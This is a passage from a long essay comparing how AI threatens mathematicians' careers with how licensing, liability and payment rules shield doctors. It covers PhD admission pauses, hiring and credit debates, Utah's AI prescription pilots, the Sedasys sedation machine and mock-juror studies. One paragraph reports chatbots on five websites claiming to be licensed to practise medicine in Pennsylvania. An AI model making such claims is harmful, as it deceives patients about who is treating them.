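Two American universities have paused admissions to their mathematics PhD in particular. George Washington University did so for 2026–27, along with four other doctoral programmes, so that it could keep paying its current students. It has since announced funded mathematics places for autumn 2027. AI is unlikely to have been the reason for the pause, since the university reopened the programme after a year in which AI solved a series of famous problems.

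The case of Dartmouth College is less clear. In November 2026 it cancelled 2027–28 admissions to its mathematics PhD programme, which normally takes seven to nine students a year, after applications had started arriving. The college says it is reviewing the mathematics department, and it is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending. An unnamed Dartmouth mathematics professor told a Chinese newspaper that the main causes were weaker federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities. The professor added that AI had made it harder to justify continuing to train mathematicians in the traditional way, and estimated that each PhD costs at least half a million dollars over five years. By that estimate, a year's intake costs about $4 million, less than a tenth of the savings the college wants.

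In Britain, the University of Dundee decided to close its mathematics courses after more than a century because too few students were applying, according to Times Higher Education's *Maths course closure at Dundee a ‘national tragedy’* (2026). Its recruitment had fallen before AI's biggest successes.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the academic mathematics jobs available since those successes. The first full hiring season after them is under way, for jobs that start in autumn 2027.

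AI could also reduce the number of mathematicians by driving them away. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous PhD student plans to leave academia after finishing. The student says this is because the profession is turning into "something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's superior ability. One letter doesn't establish a trend, but talk of replacement may have put medical students off radiology in much the same way.

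### Whether students will pay to learn from people

Koberda and Kontorovich ask whether people will still pay for mathematical expertise, then what universities will look for when they hire, and finally how PhD students should prepare.

In the first stage, they grant their opponents more than the Solved Axiom by supposing that AI also explains mathematics better than people do and chooses better research questions, and that governments, charities and companies stop funding human research. They still expect students to want human teachers of deep mathematics, and add that people who can think deeply lead richer lives. They conclude that students will keep paying tuition to study with experts.

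Kontorovich cites how much children disliked video lessons during the Covid pandemic as evidence that people prefer human teachers. This shows that students want a person with them, but not that the person must be an expert. If AI explained mathematics better than any professor, a university could put a cheaper assistant in the classroom and leave the hard questions to the AI, much as a clinical officer with a language model might do a doctor's work. Kontorovich replies that nobody can answer penetrating questions without understanding the material deeply, but under his assumptions the AI could answer them.

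In Kontorovich's argument, students or their parents pay for everything. He believes that deep thinkers will also earn more, but he leaves that belief out because he wants to assume as little as possible. His argument therefore depends on enough people buying an expensive education that may enrich their lives without raising their incomes. Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University whom D'Agostino quotes, describes mathematics as "a tradition that has benefited society despite not having any market value".

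Koberda accepts that human understanding will stay valuable but doubts that the institutions will last. He asks why people who want to think deeply should choose mathematics if AI has already explored all of it. Kontorovich expects universities that keep their mathematicians to do better than those that don't, and others to copy them. Koberda answers that this could take decades, and that if most universities cut their departments at once, there might be nobody left to teach the next generation. He mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have done so.

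### Whether governments, donors and companies will pay

Etingof and Gerovitch, who teach at MIT, expect money for mathematicians to come from several sources. They think society will need mathematicians to decide which questions matter, interpret what AI discovers and work on AI safety. They add that mathematicians who leave universities have always found good jobs, and that endowments will keep funding some academic posts.

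The endowments are the most reliable of these, since they don't depend on anybody's opinion of AI. But they support a limited number of posts, and the two mathematicians say only that the share is "noticeable". Their argument about outside employers is weaker, because those employers have hired mathematicians for analytical skill that AI increasingly supplies. Some new jobs exist. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman announced in the week he received his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, but we can't judge an ordinary graduate's prospects from a medallist's.

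In the blog version of *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department. They argue that because nobody knows which expertise society will need, and expertise takes years to build, society should maintain a reserve of experts and keep them in practice. Taxpayers would pay for this reserve. They pay willingly for firefighters because they have seen fires, but they might not notice a shortage of mathematicians until it was too late. András Juhász of the University of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to the public and funders. The fire department comparison also doesn't establish how large the reserve should be, which could be much smaller than today's profession.

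Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, uses the history of useful discoveries to argue for public funding. In his post for Windows on Theory, he recalls that the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which now underlies much of the cryptography that protects secrets. Since nobody can predict which ideas will prove useful, Barak thinks it unwise to replace curious people with AI systems. Even if AI did the job equally well, he argues, society would take decades to find out.

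That is a good reason to keep paying people to do mathematics, but it will persuade only a government that takes a long view. The recent cuts suggest that the American government may not. Barak acknowledges that mathematics funding has changed before and can change again. Mathematics flourished in the centuries of noble patrons he describes, but very few people were paid to do it, so that history offers little reassurance to PhD students looking for jobs.

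### How the service courses could go

Avigad's doubts are about the sources of money that an ordinary mathematics department depends on most. The survival of professional chess doesn't reassure him, partly because it is hard to make a living as a chess tutor. Unlike chess, mathematics has students who are required to take it, but it could lose some of them at university.

Students can already use AI to do their homework in service courses. A mathematics department could test them in class without AI, but Avigad objects that engineers will have AI in their careers, so a course that forbids it doesn't train them for their work. Engineering departments would then stop sending their students. He doesn't expect this to happen overnight, but thinks it would be hard to recover from.

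Suppose a department has 50 professors and does a fifth of its teaching for students taking mathematics degrees, with the rest in service courses. If it lost all the service courses and cut posts in proportion, 10 professors would remain and 40 would lose their jobs. Kontorovich would still be right that demand for experts had survived.

Avigad assumes that engineering students take mathematics mainly to solve problems that AI can now solve. They may also need it to notice when an AI's answer makes no sense, and that need grows as they rely on AI more. But engineering departments could teach this themselves and keep the tuition money, as cardiologists kept the patients whom surgeons used to treat.

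Etingof and Gerovitch base their argument on the inertia of universities, which still teach in classrooms even though excellent free lectures have been online for years, because they don't simply choose the cheapest way to deliver information. This inertia probably protects existing posts for some time. It protects newcomers less, because a university can slowly shrink a department by not replacing professors who retire.

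Ken Ono, a mathematician who has left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, gave students a harsher warning at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," he said, or into one very different from what they had expected. Quanta Magazine describes anger, frustration and new questions at every slide. Top mathematicians had already met at OpenAI's offices in August to discuss what would be left for people to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026).

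Ono's company stands to gain if AI takes over proving, which is a reason to treat his warning with caution, though he could still be right. The warning fits a career spent mainly on proving theorems better than it fits teaching calculus, because this year's calculus students still need a teacher.

### Papers as evidence of ability

Universities relied heavily on published proofs as a sign of understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis mocks the resulting rules, under which definitions are worth nothing, explaining things counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

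Kontorovich says that amateurs now type "do a brkthru" into an AI and get a breakthrough. He argues that a written proof may be as useful to mathematics as before, but it is no longer evidence about the person whose name is on it.

Journals and websites also have to cope with the number of papers. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the writer Harris, who fears that peer review will collapse under a flood of plausible papers written by language models. In October 2025 arXiv, the site where mathematicians and scientists post papers before publication, stopped accepting surveys and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them. The rule reduces the load on the site's volunteers, but readers still can't tell from a paper that passes it how much its author understands.

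In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo of Renmin University of China (2026) proposes that credit for a paper should exclude everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains is the human contribution, such as choosing the problem, inventing a concept or finding a decisive way to restate the question. Guo would apply this rule to every paper, because nobody can reliably tell from the writing whether an author used AI.

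The tools keep improving, so a student who started on a problem in 2024 and solved it by hand in 2026 might get no credit because a new model could solve it in an afternoon. Judging the work by the tools of 2024 would be fairer, but then two people could get different credit for the same result depending on when they started. If the Solved Axiom came true, subtracting what the tools can do would leave nobody with any credit.

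Etingof and Gerovitch take almost the opposite view, that a theorem proved with a lot of help from AI should count as much as one proved without it. They want committees to judge mathematicians without considering where their theorems came from.

In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October advise the profession to stop giving most credit to whoever first proves a result, especially when AI could produce the argument with little effort. They would credit people who turn an important AI proof into readable mathematics, pose new questions, write formal proofs or maintain shared libraries. They would still value what a mathematician learned from an independent proof or partial progress that AI later duplicated, which Guo's rule would subtract. Job applications might include videos in which candidates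 explain mathematics, and departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans.

Some of these new signals may quickly stop being useful. AI already writes formal proofs, and a fluent written explanation is no better evidence of understanding than a written proof. A list of credited activities can lengthen a candidate's CV without showing the committee what the candidate knows.

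### Hiring by talks and questions

Koberda and Kontorovich's second stage deals with this problem. They expect universities to hire people who understand a lot of difficult mathematics and can explain it aloud. Experts should test that understanding by listening to a talk and asking questions. Kontorovich says it usually takes three to five years to absorb a deep piece of mathematics, and three to five minutes of a job talk to discover that a candidate hasn't done so.

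Etingof and Gerovitch also want hiring to rely far more on talks, interviews and long conversations. They would still use recommendation letters, but only from people who know the candidate well.

A hiring committee that interviewed 200 applicants for an hour each would need five weeks of full working days. It would have to shorten the list first, probably by using recommendation letters and the reputation of each candidate's university, which would help students from famous departments. Written papers gave unknown mathematicians a way to be noticed without connections.

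Koberda worries that oral tests reward eloquent native speakers and give a few senior people too much power to decide what counts as good taste. Kontorovich agrees that confidence, accent and looks will affect judgements and sees no way to eliminate this completely. He expects departments that hire for the wrong reasons to fall in the rankings. Any such correction would be slow and would not help candidates who had already been unfairly rejected.

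An oral test also measures what a mathematician understands without AI, which may not be what an employer needs. A candidate who speaks hesitantly but directs AI with excellent judgement could do more for a research group than a brilliant lecturer. But the test suits teaching, the largest source of money for mathematicians' jobs, because a teacher's job is to explain things aloud.

### Jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI

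The mathematician Max Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI, give AI-free papers extra credit in promotion decisions and set rules against AI in students' work.

Barak objects that a subject with applications can't reject useful discoveries just because AI helped make them, and asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that someone else proved with AI. Reserved posts would also be hard to enforce. If Guo is right that nobody can reliably detect AI in finished work, they would depend on candidates' honesty, which would give dishonest candidates an advantage.

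Weinreich's idea is like keeping a few surgeons in practice at open operations. A few mathematicians who work without AI could likewise preserve a skill and provide an independent check. Etingof and Gerovitch respect colleagues who refuse to use AI, whom they call "AI vegans", but would not judge them by a separate standard. The October group at Harvard wants to maintain ways of contributing to mathematics that don't require AI, without reserving jobs for people who avoid it.

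### What PhD students should still do by hand

A month before that meeting, 24 mathematicians from prominent research universities such as Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley met at Harvard to discuss PhD education (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). They also heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs. D'Agostino reports that they recommended training PhD students to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the public, and making this a degree requirement. Dartmouth, where D'Agostino earned her doctorate, already has its PhD students spend a term on how people learn mathematics before they teach their own courses.

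Manuel Rivera of Purdue University argues in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) that students develop the maturity to judge AI's output only by struggling with problems, getting confused and finding their own way out of dead ends. He requires his students to disclose whether and how they use AI. Po-Shen Loh argues that the people he expects to steer AI will need skills that only research keeps sharp.

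Other mathematicians have the same worry about the whole profession. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto fears that human understanding of mathematics could stall even while AI becomes superhuman at it. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he says he thinks this could well happen if universities don't adapt. According to *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Terence Tao wants a deliberate move to a new kind of mathematics in which AI strengthens human understanding instead of bypassing it.

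No study has yet measured whether mathematicians lose skill by using AI, and the evidence from endoscopists is mixed. But mathematicians can practise more easily than doctors, since a student can spend a month proving a known theorem without harming anyone.

PhD students have had little reason to do that, because a thesis normally has to contain new results. Etingof and Gerovitch would drop the requirement that a thesis include the first proof of anything, and accept originality in methods, questions or connections between ideas. Students could then work by hand on theorems that AI has already proved. Guo's rule for papers would discourage this work if committees applied it to theses.

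In their third stage, Koberda and Kontorovich conclude that PhD training need not change much, because deep understanding will still take years, but that departments must change how they find out whether a student has it. Kontorovich tells students to explain theorems at the blackboard without notes and to invite difficult questions. Koberda suggests returning to an argument a few days after an AI has explained it and trying to rebuild it alone. He also describes a growing idea of dividing training into an independent mode, without AI, and an augmented mode, with it.

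Kontorovich disagrees with Etingof and Gerovitch about the part of graduate training that uses AI. He doesn't want courses to spend time on prompting, which he thinks students will pick up by themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch propose small research labs in which students and a professor discuss a problem and take notes. The professor then gives the notes to an AI, and the students divide up its response to study and check. These students would have to form their own ideas before seeing the AI's, unlike the students in the medical trials who had access to a model.

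Oral examinations would take departments more time than written ones. Examining 300 students for 20 minutes each would take a professor 100 hours. Departments can examine a handful of PhD students this way each year, but hardly everyone in their service courses, where students have the most opportunity to let AI do the work.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of researchers in symplectic geometry say that people must always decide which questions are important and whether a result is interesting. They also warn that their guidelines may soon be obsolete.

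## Licences, liability and ownership: where medicine and mathematics differ

Doctors work under legally binding rules, some of which would keep them employed even if software could do everything they do. Mathematicians have hardly any such rules. They can advise one another on how to use AI, but nobody has to take the advice. If these rules are much of the reason doctors have fared well, mathematicians can't expect to fare as well.

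### Who may practise

Each American state licenses its own doctors, and treating patients without a licence is generally a crime. An applicant must earn a medical degree, pass a series of examinations and complete at least a year of residency. Since 1997 Congress has also capped, for most hospitals, the number of residents whose training Medicare will pay for, so the number of doctors can grow only slowly when demand rises.

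A medical licence keeps out unlicensed competitors, but it doesn't protect doctors from other specialties or from whoever sets their fees. Cardiologists hold the same licence as heart surgeons and took many of their patients. Medicare cut the fee for cataract surgery even though only doctors may perform it.

Nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem, so the 23-year-old who solved one of Erdős's problems with ChatGPT didn't have to ask anyone's permission. The closest equivalents to medical licensing are outside research. American insurers need a qualified actuary to sign a statement about the money they hold for future claims, and the bodies that accredit American universities generally expect teachers to have a graduate degree in or near their subject. The degree requirement protects some of the teaching jobs that support mathematicians, but a university could satisfy it with lecturers on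 short contracts who do no research.

### State laws on AI as a clinician

Illinois's governor signed a law against AI therapy in August 2025, according to AJMC (2026), a health-care news site. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans, which are Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A wider count in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), written for an app maker, found that 16 states had passed 18 laws on such software by October, all within two years. Most are not bans, and twelve cover companion chatbots, requiring them to disclose that they are AI and to direct users in crisis to help.

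Therapy is mostly conversation, so a language model can attempt nearly all of it. These seven states have therefore put a legal barrier where the technical barrier is weakest, but the legal barrier also needs enforcing. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to be licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania when reporters there prompted them during the state's crackdown.

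Utah, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. For Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

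Doctors approve every renewal in the first phase. In the second, they will review each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in the third they will check only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can handle that class alone. Even if they found no serious errors in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80.

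The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and interactions, and also the risk that without a doctor's regular reassessment a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The letter is dated 20 April, though the Associated Press placed it in March. The department refused the next day to suspend the pilot. It reminded the board that its role was advisory, which meant the doctors who oversee licensing in Utah could not stop the state from waiving the licensing rules. The department also complained that members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

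About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. When its doctors disagreed with the software, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

In April the department assured the board that Doctronic's system could not start anyone on a new drug. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month and includes three stages of review by doctors. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of such "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

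Utah is also considering what should replace the temporary waivers. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, state officials asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals and listed "physician licensure" as one possible model. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards. Software could then hold something close to the licence that now protects doctors.

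### Sedasys, the machine that sedated patients

Doctors have also successfully resisted a machine that no law banned. For colonoscopies, many American doctors like to use propofol, a sedative that acts and wears off quickly. Too much of it can stop a patient's breathing, so an anaesthesiologist or a specially trained nurse usually gives it. Sedasys, a machine made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, could give it instead. According to the FDA, it delivered the drug while monitoring the patient's oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness, and it limited the depth of sedation. A nurse or the doctor doing the colonoscopy could run it.

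In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval of Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device (The Hospitalist). The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the panel that safety data were lacking, and it welcomed the FDA's rejection of the device in 2010 (Becker's ASC, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The company appealed, and in May 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys for healthy patients having a routine colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut (Johnson & Johnson, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System*, 2013).

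The approval required an anaesthesia provider to be on call, but the FDA did not make clear whether that meant in the room or somewhere in the building. The machine could lower the dose by itself, but only a clinician could raise it. Hospitals therefore could not entirely do without the expert.

The economics were worse, because hospitals paid for Sedasys while insurers got the savings. In *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), an article from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, an anaesthesia manager put the cost of Sedasys at $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. Insurers paid the provider a separate fee, but the hospital had to buy supplies for Sedasys out of the single payment it received for the procedure. If a hospital used the machine for 2,000 patients a year, insurers would save at least $1.2 million in separate fees, while the hospital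 would spend $300,000 to $400,000 on supplies, as well as up to $200,000 on the machine.

Sales of Sedasys began in October 2014 and the company abandoned it in March 2016, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and more satisfied patients. Another early user, Loma Linda in California, found that it took longer to set up and reserved it for patients who were hard to sedate by other means.

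The government summary attributes the poor sales to the society's opposition and the FDA's conditions, while the nurses' article puts more weight on the payment rules. One case can't show which mattered more. The opposition was about safety as well as income, since propofol is dangerous in untrained hands. Still, a cheaper machine that worked for thousands of patients left the market, and anaesthesia providers kept the work. The case fits Dranove and Garthwaite's general point that AI in medicine may need "buy-in from the very individuals whose success it threatens".

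AI companies did not need such support from mathematicians. The Fields medallists who protested in September 2026 had more prestige than any medical society, but Alpöge and Claude still published their proof ten weeks later. Publication did not require a regulator's approval or a hospital that expected to profit from the proof.

### Who gets the blame

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the injury through that failure. Software complicates the question of whether the doctor failed, because a jury can now compare the doctor's opinion with the software's output.

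Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, one without AI and four with it. The results below are for a stroke patient whose brain bleed the radiologist missed, and come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

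| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but was much more likely to lose the case when the software had been right. Bernstein suspects that people think AI gets everything right, which would explain why figures on its errors helped the radiologist.

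In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's opinion. The percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts because these jurors read a short summary, whereas real ones hear witnesses and argue with each other. The differences between versions are more trustworthy because each juror was randomly assigned a version.

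A hospital that followed the advice would have its radiologists read flagged scans twice, which takes longer. In Sweden the software saved work by removing second readings, and fear of lawsuits could bring some of them back. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, also warns that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong will have that used against them, so it is safer to agree and send the patient for more tests. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight. Legal pressure might lead radiologists to give it more, but it would do so whether or not the AI was right.

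Treatment advice produces a similar pattern. Legal scholars had expected doctors to risk liability by following AI advice that departed from standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

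The 1,202 Americans rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it, with average scores of 5.45 and 4.74. When the advice was unusual, the scores were 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it, a gap too small to matter. A group of 248 German doctors also thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Their opinion counts because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

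Liability therefore gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved and doctors a reason to follow the software's suggestions. This protects doctors' jobs more than their standing, because a doctor whose main role is to take the blame needs less skill than one who makes the decision.

The protection also depends on patients having nobody else to sue. Mello says courts haven't worked out who is liable when AI prescribes, mostly because nobody has brought a case. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. In a second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, the state waived enforcement of its licensing rules but kept patients' right to sue, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If insurers become willing to cover software at a reasonable price, hospitals won't need a doctor just to accept liability.

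Nobody sues a mathematician over a false theorem. The author loses some reputation, and whoever relied on the theorem bears the consequences. No court or insurer requires anyone to take responsibility for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the Association for Human Mathematics may be right that no person can.

### Buying a scanner and renting a model

CT scanners are so expensive that patients can only use them at a hospital or clinic, which has to employ trained staff to run the scanner and a doctor to read the results. The manufacturers mostly sold machines and left medicine to the doctors.

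AI companies rent their models to anybody with an internet connection, and prices are falling fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test, at 75% accuracy, cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

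The best AI performance is still expensive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the average American radiologist earned in 2025 and more than the half a million dollars that a Dartmouth professor estimated a five-year PhD costs. Few mathematics departments could pay that for even one person. If prices kept falling along Epoch AI's trend, the same use would cost about $185 a day a year later, but by then the companies would have used their newer models on the most interesting problems.

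Mathematicians also can't rent every model. Internal models that the companies had not released proved the Navier–Stokes result and VP ≠ VNP. Radiology departments never had to compete with a manufacturer that kept its best scanner for itself and published the diagnoses it made with it.

Medical AI is cheap to rent too. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, and the model in the Kenyan clinics cost about four cents per patient. Cost therefore no longer protects doctors from software that diagnoses or prescribes. Much of their remaining protection comes from licences, payment rules and the physical parts of the job.

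### Checking a proof and checking a diagnosis

Volunteers used Lean to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, whereas doctors often can't be sure of a diagnosis even weeks later. In the Boston trial of AMIE, about half of the final diagnoses had not been confirmed by any test. Utah's officials fall back on comparing opinions. They report that doctors agree with Doctronic's software about as often as they agree with each other, which is reassuring only to the extent that the doctors are right.

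The difference also affects how quickly AI improves in each field. A company can let a model attempt a huge number of proofs and reward it for those that Lean accepts, but nobody can try out treatments on patients that way. Confirming that a treatment works is frustratingly slow, but the delay gives doctors time to adapt that mathematicians did not have.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, partly because Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so it will accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who knows both conventions has to notice the difference and judge whether the result is worth having. This takes an expert, but there is little of it to do for each proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists had vetted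 one short statement, which was enough for all 17 million lines.

### What the rules cost patients

Economists and reformers have long complained that professional rules raise prices and keep useful tools from the public. The Sedasys sedation machine is evidence for this, since it would have saved insurers hundreds of dollars per patient. Utah officials point to families who struggle to afford care, and they have heard from people who liked renewing prescriptions at any hour and in their own language. Where doctors are scarce, as in Kenya, letting only doctors diagnose would leave many patients without a diagnosis.

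Doctors argue that a tool may look harmless until enough people have used it. The American College of Physicians asked Utah's board to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. That demand is reasonable, because the company itself rated the risk in the cases where doctors disagreed with its software. It can also be met with evidence. A phased trial like Utah's allows a tool more freedom if it performs well, whereas under a ban on AI therapy, even a company with excellent results would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. Payment rules can be as bad as a ban, as Johnson & Johnson discovered after it had satisfied the FDA.

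Rules that protect doctors' work from automation are easiest to defend when they last only as long as the doubt about the tool, so doctors who rely on them will probably lose some of them. Mathematicians would struggle to justify such rules at all. States license doctors because a bad one can injure a patient who has no way of judging the treatment. An amateur who uses a chatbot and posts a wrong proof wastes some readers' time, and if the proof is written in Lean, a computer can reject it before anyone reads it.
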